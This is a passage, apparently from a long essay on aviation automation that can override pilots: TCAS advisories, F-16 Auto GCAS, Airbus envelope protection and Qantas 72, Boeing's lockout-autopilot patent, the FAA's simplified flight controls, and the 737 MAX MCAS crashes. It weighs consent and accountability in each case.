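Under either method, correct responses to climb and descend advisories, the kind at issue over Überlingen, never exceeded 33%. About 40% of pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or not far enough. The danger from a poor response also varies. In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so no second crew was relying on a coordinated manoeuvre.

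The radar study did not cover pilots' reasons, but a survey of 3,800 pilots did. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that the main reason for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The Überlingen collision gives more cause to distrust this reason than any other, although many of those pilots were presumably flying in daylight.

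*TCAS RA Survey* found that about 15% of pilots who had received an advisory in the previous five years had been in an event where the crew did not follow it. The survey was voluntary, and pilots who respond too weakly may well believe they complied, which could explain why this figure looks much better than the radar results. If weak responses count as compliance, the radar study shows that about 14% of advisories were not followed after eight seconds, close to what pilots reported.

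Compared with Inagaki and Sheridan's hypothetical 70% of drivers who heed a warning, these rates suggest that a legal duty to obey does not by itself make an instruction as dependable as an override.

### Letting the autopilot obey

Airbus has responded by having the aircraft carry out the instruction. Its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents a function called AP/FD (autopilot/flight director) TCAS as a remedy for advisories that pilots do not follow correctly. If the autopilot is on when a resolution advisory arrives, it flies the climb or descent itself. If the autopilot is off, the flight director, a display that guides manual flying, shows the pilot how to fly it. A companion function, TCAS Alert Prevention, slows the climb or descent of an aircraft that is nearing its assigned altitude quickly, to reduce needless advisories.

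The pilot can end the automatic manoeuvre by disconnecting the autopilot, for example with the button on the sidestick, and then fly by hand. This explicitly revokes the autopilot's authority, but the pilot still has to follow the advisory unless one of the exceptions applies.

With AP/FD TCAS, the aircraft follows the advisory unless the pilot deliberately refuses it, so a startled pilot who freezes has complied, whereas in an older aircraft the same pilot would have disobeyed. That should help with late and weak responses, which make up much of the problem in the radar data. It also makes a false advisory more dangerous if the crew do not notice the error.

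Pilots can also turn off resolution advisories in advance by setting TCAS to give only traffic advisories. The rules allow this mainly after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 that reported this mode for at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet. They believe most were crew mistakes. The setting alone is therefore poor evidence that a crew meant to withdraw consent, especially since the crew may not notice it while the display still shows nearby traffic.

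### Too low for an instruction

At low altitude, TCAS issues no resolution advisories, because a descent could take the aircraft into the ground and because aircraft around an airport often pass close to one another safely. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an American army helicopter over the Potomac. The collision killed all 64 people aboard the jet and all three in the helicopter, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*.

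A presentation by the NTSB (2026) showed that the jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They received no resolution advisory because TCAS is designed to suppress resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. Another NTSB (2026) presentation to the same meeting described the airline's rules, which followed FAA guidance. Pilots had to obey a resolution advisory immediately, but they could not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone and had to try to see the other aircraft first.

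Unlike an ordinary warning, the traffic advisory came with a rule against manoeuvring on the warning alone, because a pilot who turns or descends on vague information may fly into the aircraft she is trying to avoid. Until the crew saw the helicopter, they therefore had neither an instruction to follow nor permission to act. No one disobeyed an instruction, and the people who set the height limits, designed the routes and chose the equipment made the relevant decisions. The helicopter had no integrated system for alerting its crew to traffic.

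According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, investigators concluded that two newer collision avoidance systems, ACAS Xa for large aeroplanes and ACAS Xr for helicopters, could have significantly reduced the risk. The European Commission (2025) has accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 on the larger turbine aeroplanes that must carry a collision avoidance system. The NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA. Ryan reported in *NTSB* (2026) that the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's replies unacceptable by September 2026. One of these was the FAA's position on requiring aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

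The rules in TCAS II were written by hand, whereas the engineers of ACAS X assign numerical penalties to outcomes such as a collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversal. A computer then works out in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in a table. This resembles weighing a crash against a blocked lane change, except that someone has to choose the numbers. The method may prevent more collisions, but it also makes an individual advisory harder to explain to a pilot or a court. Saying that the advisory had the lowest expected penalty would be accurate but not very satisfying, and the people who chose the penalties would have to supply the rest of the explanation.

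### Final authority under a duty to obey

Section 91.3 still makes an American pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, and TCAS II does not physically prevent her from ignoring an advisory. But under the duty to obey, she no longer decides which manoeuvre would best avoid a collision, only whether following the advisory would be unsafe.

BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the last word, but said the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This is convincing when a pilot is judging two aircraft at night from one cockpit, but less convincing when the pilot knows about something the system does not take into account. ICAO therefore tells pilots to put other critical warnings first, such as a stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, so it could direct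 a crew towards one.

A pilot who refuses a correct advisory has little protection. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, which gave its crew an excuse that a crew today would not have. Refusing an advisory because the pilot can see the other aircraft is harder to defend in Europe than in the United States, where guidance has recognised that exception.

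Obeying a wrong advisory should be easier to defend. The pilot has eight seconds, a legal duty to obey and no way to check the computer's work, so she lacks the knowledge and control that would justify blaming her. She would be more accountable if another warning had clearly shown that the manoeuvre was dangerous. Otherwise, the maker should be accountable for a defect in the system, and the regulator for requiring pilots to trust it.

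The procedures in force in 2002 were less clear about responsibility. Once a crew left its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. Yet ICAO also said that TCAS did not change the responsibilities of pilots and controllers. If a crew following an advisory had climbed and collided with a third aircraft, the controller would have had no duty to keep the two apart, and the pilots would have had no radar picture with which to do so themselves.

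## Flight limits that pilots can and cannot overrule

A pilot who has fainted cannot follow instructions. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly 9g, nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "pull up", and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then the F-16 rolled upright and climbed by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

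*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval, but the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. Airliners have built-in flight limits that can be harder to override, and Boeing has patented an autopilot that nobody aboard could disconnect.

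### A pull-up at the last moment

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and motion and compares that path with a map of the terrain stored on board. It cannot simply wait until the aircraft is very low, because a fast dive can make a crash unavoidable while the ground is still far below. The computer therefore keeps simulating its own rescue. Let x be the aircraft's present state, including its position and speed, and let φ(t, x) be its state t seconds after a recovery begins. If A is the set of all states clear of the terrain, the safe states are:

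S = {x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}

The aircraft is safe as long as a recovery started now would clear the ground throughout. When the simulated recovery comes too close to the terrain, the computer carries it out. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and returns control to the pilot once the path ahead is clear. The F-16 version uses only this manoeuvre, which makes it easier to verify and familiar to pilots, who learn the same recovery in training.

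Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, so the Air Force did not want the system to act whenever a crash was merely possible. Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a "nuisance". *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) also uses the term when the danger is real but the system acts too early. To find out what counted as too early, in 1995 researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated their timing and their anxiety.

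The results gave the designers a limit in seconds. "Time available" is how long the aircraft can continue on its path before it is too late to recover without touching the ground. An automatic recovery is not considered a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Earlier systems had used height, which is a poor guide because the height lost in 1.5 seconds depends on the rate of descent. The student's F-16 was losing more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet. In a gentle descent of 100 feet per second, it would be only 150 feet.

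Waiting this long reduces false interventions because pilots who know what they are doing rarely get so close to a crash. It also makes it easier to presume consent. A pilot who has not pulled up by then has probably fainted, lost track of which way is up or become fixed on a target. According to Air Force Magazine, the first pilot the system rescued was making a steep strafing attack. He was flying towards the ground deliberately but presumably did not intend to hit it.

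### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked three requirements, from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance, even though it puts the system's purpose last.

*Do no harm* means that the system must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. It must stay inactive during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a component it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. *Do no harm* also means that the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery.

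*Do not interfere* means leaving the pilot free to fly low, attack targets and keep close formation, all of which the system must allow, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine. The pilot can turn the system off or choose a "min" setting, which shrinks the safety buffers for low flying but gives less protection. A pilot who chooses "min" partly withdraws consent, which a simple on-off switch would not allow.

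The third requirement, *prevent collisions*, applies only within the limits set by the other two. Auto GCAS will therefore fail to prevent some crashes that a more aggressive system might prevent. The loss appears to be small, since its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision that had happened before.

Engineers also have a practical reason to avoid false interventions, because pilots can switch the system off. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose its protection in real emergencies. The earlier comparison between warnings and overrides treated the harm from each false intervention separately. If one mistake can end the use of the system, the harm also includes the loss of every later rescue it would have made.

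### What pilots thought of it, and whom it saved

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted the system most for avoiding false alarms. They also valued its record in tests and its familiar recovery manoeuvre. They said that two arrows on their display, which move towards each other as a recovery approaches, helped them to anticipate it.

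The test pilots interviewed were not typical users, since they had seen the system work many times, and the interviews cannot show how much each feature mattered. Auto GCAS is supposed to protect pilots who fly as they did before they had it. Lyons and colleagues worry about too much trust as well as too little. Pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more recklessly, and could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go.

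The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but stopped the programme. According to Shapiro, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the evidence in 2003 and found that the accident figures left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. In later tests, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

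Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither gives a date for its total, so the difference may be one recent rescue. Both pilot totals exceed the ten lives the Air Force had predicted the system would save over the F-16 fleet's remaining service.

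Someone has to judge that each of these aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The student's instructor had to watch the cockpit recording to find out whether Auto GCAS or the student had pulled up. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself. The case for the system is still strong. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and most of the rescued pilots would presumably have died that way.

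### Limits that hold and limits that yield

Auto GCAS replaces everything the pilot is doing with a manoeuvre of its own. A gentler method changes the pilot's command only as much as safety requires. The computer sends the aircraft the command u that minimises ‖u − u*‖², the squared difference from the pilot's command u*, while keeping the aircraft in a safe state. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how engineers tried this kind of method on an experimental F-16.

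Airliners have had a simpler version of the idea for decades. Modern Airbus aircraft are fly-by-wire and have a sidestick for each pilot. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft within a "flight envelope", a set of limits on things like speed, bank angle and the load on the wings. A pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side will bank an A330 to 67 degrees and no further.

Boeing has traditionally let pilots feel a limit through the controls. On the 777, which is also fly-by-wire, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it. Boeing's limits are therefore soft protections, unlike Airbus's hard ones, although an Airbus crew can also lose or remove the protections by switching off computers that the protections depend on.

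Hard protection helps most when a pilot needs all the performance the aircraft has. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the sidestick fully back and let the computers find the steepest climb that will not stall the wings. A Boeing pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull, while probably frightened.

The argument for soft protection is that pilots may need to exceed the designers' limits in an emergency. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a plunge over the Pacific with a pull-up of about 5g, roughly twice the load the aircraft was meant to withstand in service. The pull-up bent the wings, but the aircraft landed safely. An Airbus's limits would have prevented that pull-up, but they might also have prevented the plunge, in which the 747 rolled far past the bank angle an Airbus normally permits.

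Both arguments assume that the computers know what the aircraft is doing.

### When the protection was wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. One of its three air data units began mixing false values, or spikes, into its measurements. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain began flying by hand. The crew received false warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast.

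Two minutes later the nose suddenly dropped. ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators, traces this to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Too large an angle causes a stall, so the flight computers pushed the nose down to prevent one, although there was no danger of a stall.

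The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet before he recovered. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less violently, and again the captain's sidestick had no effect at first. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

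The designers had anticipated a faulty sensor. The computers normally averaged the angle of attack from the first two units and checked both against the third. If either of the first two readings differed too much from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could reach the part of the program that controlled the aircraft.

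Auto GCAS has a rule against acting when a component has failed, but that rule works only if the computer can recognise the failure. The faulty unit on Flight 72 labelled its false air data as valid. Its built-in tests could not detect this type of fault, and investigators never established what triggered it.

Turning off the autopilot did not help either. Most pilots take back control that way, but Airbus's protections also work when a person is flying. The captain was already flying manually, in the ordinary sense, when the computers stopped responding to his inputs. If he had been able to override the limit by applying more force to the controls, he could have resisted the first dive. It is hard to say how many injuries this would have prevented, since the command lasted less than two seconds and at least 60 seated passengers had not fastened their belts.

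The ATSB knew of no other case of this design flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It judged a worse outcome very unlikely and found the flaw rare enough to meet the certification standard for a hazard of this severity, but Airbus still redesigned the program. One accident in 28 million hours is a good record, but settling the argument with Boeing over hard protection would also require a count of the stalls and overloads it prevented. That count is hard to get because investigators rarely examine flights that don't crash.

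The investigators had no power to assign blame, but they called the crew's response timely and appropriate, and their main findings concerned the flight computers and the air data unit. A thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, *QANTAS Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008*, links to a news story reporting that 150 passengers won a settlement worth millions of dollars from Airbus and Northrop Grumman, which made the data unit. The settlement does not establish fault, and the forum post is weak evidence of its terms. Still, it would have been hard to justify holding the captain accountable for the two seconds in which the aircraft did not respond to his inputs.

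### An autopilot that nobody aboard can disconnect

Flight 72 would have been safer if a pilot could have overruled the computer. In a hijacking, though, the person giving the commands may be the danger. In 2003 Boeing applied for a patent on an autopilot that would lock everyone aboard out of the controls, and it received the patent in 2006.

In the published application *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, Brown, Cameron and colleagues (2004) start from the weakness of locked cockpit doors. A pilot may open the door to stop a hijacker from killing a passenger. An armed guard may give way for the same reason, or lose a fight. They propose removing the human decision that a hijacker's threat is meant to influence.

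The system could start in several ways. A pilot might press a button, or a sensor might detect someone trying to force the cockpit door. People on the ground could also start it by radio, including airline staff and government agencies such as the FBI and CIA. It would then:

1. disconnect the cockpit controls;
2. switch its power to a supply that people aboard cannot reach, so that pulling a circuit breaker has no effect;
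3. alert the authorities and perhaps nearby aircraft;
4. follow a stored route or commands from the ground, and land at a chosen site such as a military airfield.

In one version, only a ground crew could release the controls, after the aircraft had landed and the threat was over. In another, officials could release them by radio during the flight.

A pilot who presses the button consents in advance to having anything she says later disregarded, because a hijacker may be forcing her to say it. If hijackers know this, they have nothing to gain by threatening her. The door sensor and the radio command involve no such consent from the pilot, and none of the three involves an act of consent by the passengers.

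The crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 is an argument for automatic ground-collision avoidance that pilots cannot switch off. In March 2015 the copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit, behind a door strengthened to keep out hijackers, and flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The flight envelope protections did not stop him, because a steady descent towards a mountain can stay within every limit. A collision-avoidance system like Auto GCAS might have pulled the aircraft up, but he could have disabled it if it had an off switch.

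Brown and colleagues were concerned with unauthorised people, not with a pilot who meant to crash. Their door sensor might still have worked, because it would respond to repeated pounding and the captain tried to break the door down. Controllers on the ground could not get an answer from the cockpit, and they could have used the radio command if they had realised in time what was happening.

The most obvious objection is that a false intervention could last until landing. Brown and colleagues set a minimum force for the door sensor, which they expect to screen out "at least most" accidental blows. That is not enough if the remaining ones can lock out a healthy crew. The pilots might then be unable to change course while the autopilot flew into a storm or followed a route chosen before an engine failed. Flight 72's captain regained control after two seconds, and even that delay was dangerous.

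Letting officials on the ground release the controls by radio would help with a false alarm, but it would weaken the defence against threats. Hijackers would gain nothing by threatening the pilots, but the decision would now rest with the officials, and hijackers could threaten to kill passengers unless they gave the controls back. If officials had no way to release the controls in flight, such threats would not work, but officials also could not return control to the pilots after a correct report that the system had malfunctioned.

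The radio link creates another danger, because someone who forged the signal might take control of the aircraft and leave its pilots unable to regain it. The application discusses using dedicated links and giving these signals priority, but does not explain how the aircraft would check that a signal was genuine.

Denying the crew access to the power supply also prevents them from cutting power in other emergencies, such as when equipment begins to smoke. The granted patent, also called *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, includes a device that limits the power in the hidden circuit. This gives some protection against an electrical fault, but the crew still could not disconnect the circuit.

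FlightGlobal reported on the patent when it was granted, but a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. It does not show that Boeing ever installed the system in an airliner. If someone did install it, the pilot in command would still be the final authority under section 91.3, even after the system had taken that authority away. The people who started the system and sent its commands should then be accountable for the flight. A law permitting such a system would need to name them beforehand, especially if they worked for an intelligence agency that does not usually explain its decisions.

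### Small aircraft without ordinary controls

American regulators have since accepted a milder form of hard protection for aircraft whose pilots may have little training. In July 2025 the FAA published the Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) rule. It lets manufacturers of light-sport aircraft, which are small and fairly simple, designate a model as having "simplified flight controls".

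In an ordinary aircraft the pilot moves the control surfaces and sets the engine power, either directly or through computers. With simplified controls, she might choose a destination or tell the aircraft to climb, and automation would do the rest. Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 22.180* (2025) sets three conditions:

- **Automation.** The aircraft must control its own flight path and power. The pilot can only intervene, and has no primary flight controls such as a conventional stick and rudder pedals.
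- **Protection.** The design must "inherently prevent loss of control under likely circumstances, regardless of pilot input".
- **A way out.** The pilot must be able to stop or change the flight quickly and safely, and the design must guard against her doing so by accident.

The pilot can cancel the plan, for example by telling the aircraft to turn back or land, but she has no equivalent of an autopilot's disconnect button that would let her fly by hand. This makes sense if she has never learned to fly by hand, since giving her direct control in an emergency might be more dangerous than withholding it.

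The FAA added the words "likely circumstances" to the protection requirement before adopting it. Adams and Reese's *simplified flight controls for light sport aircraft and beyond* describes the original proposal as requiring a design that prevented loss of control regardless of what the pilot did. No engineer could guarantee that. But the added words leave a gap, because in unlikely circumstances the automation may fail and the pilot will have no ordinary controls. Flight 72's spikes were unlikely too, but its captain had a sidestick that worked again two seconds later.

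The final text also changed the pilot's role in a normal flight. The proposal would have accepted an aircraft whose pilot steered its flight path without moving individual control surfaces, but under the final text the pilot may "only intervene". An aircraft that the pilot steers continuously with a simple stick seems to fit the proposed wording much better than the final one. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the language has caused confusion in the industry, which had spent decades trying to make small aircraft easier to fly.

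Pilots should at least know what they are agreeing to. According to the FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*, the rule lets pilots at any certificate level command one of these aircraft if they have training on that particular model and an instructor's endorsement. The training gives their consent a firmer basis than simply flying the aircraft would. Whether it is enough will depend on how well it covers the automation's failures, since a pilot can learn the normal commands without learning what the aircraft will not do.

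Manufacturers get more freedom under these rules and should accept more accountability. They designate the aircraft as simplified, and Flying's *First Phase of MOSAIC Arrives, Expands Sport Pilot Privileges* explains that light-sport designs can be approved by meeting industry standards, with little FAA oversight. If such an aircraft loses control in conditions its maker should have considered likely, it would be unfair to blame the pilot, whose commands were not supposed to affect whether it stayed under control. She would be more responsible if she had chosen to fly into a storm or ignored the option to land while it was still safe.

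## The Boeing 737 MAX and an override its pilots did not know about

Pilots who train on aircraft with simplified controls at least learn that the automation exists. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 were experienced on the Boeing 737, but neither their flight manual nor their training mentioned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down while a pilot was flying by hand. They interrupted it with a thumb switch more than 20 times before they crashed. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also crashed, although their airline had received information about MCAS and they had switched it off.

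### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added MCAS to offset this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its pitch without anyone pushing or pulling the control column. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far out of position, the pilot can still raise the nose with the elevators, but has to pull hard and keep pulling.

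In its original form, MCAS worked like this:

1. **Conditions.** It could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings at low speed, were fully retracted.
2. **Trigger.** It started when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one. The flight computer in charge changed sides from one flight to the next, and each computer relied on the sensor on its own side.
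3. **Movement.** It turned the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. A full movement took a little over nine seconds.
4. **Return.** When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
5. **Repetition.** If a pilot used the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and reset. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, it acted again.

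Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to trim. But if a sensor was stuck at a high reading, each correction by the pilot reset MCAS to push the nose down again. A pilot who only partly corrected each push would end up with the nose lower every time.

Boeing also disabled a more instinctive way of stopping the movement. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back cut off any nose-down trim. This cut-off did not work while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling up. MCAS was a soft protection only in a limited sense, since pilots could overrule it with a switch but not by pulling harder. This is odd because Boeing lets 777 pilots exceed flight limits by applying more force to the controls.

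### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain noticed the automatic trim and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

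After landing, they reported the disagreement between the left and right instruments. They did not report that they had used the cutout switches, or that the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, had been active throughout the flight. The next crew therefore did not learn how the previous one had ended the override.

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta shortly after 6:20 the next morning, and the stick shaker started as the nose lifted. At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS from acting, though nothing suggests that he knew this. MCAS resumed when the flaps were fully retracted again at 6:25:27.

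For the next five minutes the captain countered each push with the trim switches while the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer told the captain he could not find it, then found it and began reading it aloud while answering a controller who kept giving new headings. The crew did not identify the problem as a runaway stabiliser, and so did not turn to the runaway stabiliser checklist, which would have directed them to the cutout switches.

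At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The stabiliser was then at about 5 units, on a scale where each unit is one degree and lower numbers mean more nose-down. The first officer trimmed the nose back up for shorter periods than the captain had. One eight-second automatic nose-down command moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and his first response recovered only 0.1. Less than a minute after taking over, he was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force and the stabiliser was at 0.3. The recordings ended at about 6:31:55, and all 189 people aboard died.

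The trim switches worked, as the captain showed by keeping control of the aircraft for so long. But they worked only if the pilot kept using them fully, and the first officer may not have realised how much effort the captain had put into doing so.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Seconds after take-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigators, gives the sequence after the crew retracted the flaps and the autopilot disconnected:

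| Local time | MCAS | Crew | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | First push, 9 seconds | Captain pulls with about 90 pounds, then trims up for 2 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 8:40:22 | Second push, about 7 seconds | Captain trims up for 9 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 8:40:38 | | First officer suggests the cutout switches; captain agrees | 2.3 units |
| 8:40:43 | Third command, with no effect | Both pilots pull on the column | 2.3 units |
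| 8:41:47 | | First officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it is not working | |
| 8:43:11 | | Crew tries the autopilot and makes two very short electric trim inputs | 2.3 units |
| 8:43:21 | Fourth push, about 5 seconds | Pilots keep pulling | 1.0 unit |

The recordings stopped 23 seconds after the last push began. The aircraft hit a field at about 500 knots, killing all 157 people aboard.

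The cutout switches worked as intended, since the third command did not move the stabiliser. But the switches held it at 2.3 units, down from 5.6 at takeoff, so the crew had ended the override without undoing its effect.

The two electric trim inputs at 8:43 show that the crew had switched the motor back on, because the recorder logs such inputs only when both switches are in their normal position. The captain had just said that pulling was not enough, so they presumably wanted the electric trim back. Criticism of the crew is hardest to answer here. A long press of the trim switch might have raised the nose, but they pressed it only briefly, and MCAS acted again five seconds later.

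### Why the off switch was not enough

Each of the 737 MAX's two cutout switches disconnected both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim. On the previous generation, one switch disconnected the autopilot's trim and the other disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could in principle turn off the automatic trim and keep their own. To stop MCAS safely on the MAX, a crew had to restore the trim electrically first, then use the switches within the five seconds before MCAS pushed the nose down again.

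A crew that did this in the wrong order had only the trim wheel and the column. At high speed, the load on the stabiliser can make the wheel too stiff to turn. The Ethiopian crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. Certification rules limit the force to 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a sustained one.

The engines were also still near take-off power, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots at 8:41:21. Reducing power would have helped, but the false sensor data had disabled part of the automatic throttle without triggering an explicit alert, and the left and right speed displays disagreed. For more than two minutes, the stick shaker warned that the aircraft was close to stalling while another alarm warned that it was flying too fast.

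Boeing had not tested pilots under these conditions. NTSB reports that its safety assessment relied on four assumptions about a stabiliser that moved without a command:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

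Boeing tested the effect on pilots by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have. The simulation did not include a failed sensor, so the pilots had no stick shaker or conflicting instrument readings to distract them. Based on this test, Boeing classed an uncommanded MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, two categories below "catastrophic". A higher rating would have imposed stricter safety requirements and made it much harder to justify relying on one sensor.

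Boeing's assumptions about pilot response agreed with FAA guidance, which treats strong control forces as brief because the pilot is expected to trim them away at once. The usual assumption was that a pilot would begin to respond within four seconds. In that time MCAS could move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, less than half the movement of a full activation. The Ethiopian captain pulled back when MCAS first pushed the nose down, but he did not use the trim switches until 14 seconds after the push began, and the crew did not use the cutout switches until 38 seconds after. The Lion Air crew never used the cutout switches.

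Boeing also had a warning from one of its test pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

The flight from Denpasar is the best evidence in Boeing's favor, because a crew who had never heard of MCAS stopped it. But MCAS had already pushed the nose down several times, and the captain had to switch the motor back on to confirm the cause. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed. A safety case that depends on pilots needs to work for most crews, and this one worked for only one of the three.

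In effect, Boeing made the pilots the backup for a single sensor without telling them.

### What Boeing told regulators and airlines

Boeing gave regulators some information about MCAS. Indonesian officials discussed the system with the company in April 2017, before they approved the aircraft. The FAA also knew about it, but different parts of the agency knew about different versions.

The version of MCAS that Boeing assessed in 2012 could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at relatively high speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, but kept the same hazard rating. Simulator pilots rated a full movement at low speed as minor, but Boeing did not have them fly the low-speed case in which the stabiliser moved for three seconds, because its engineers judged this less serious.

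In the same month, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who decided on training agreed, without knowing about the larger version of MCAS. That November, Forkner found in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speeds. He told a colleague in a message that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not correct what he had told them.

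Boeing said it omitted MCAS because the system would rarely operate and pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. This is partly reasonable, because a pilot can stop a runaway without knowing its cause. But Boeing expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* movement, whereas MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and started again later. Other automatic functions also turn the 737's trim wheel in normal flight, so a moving wheel is not alarming in itself.

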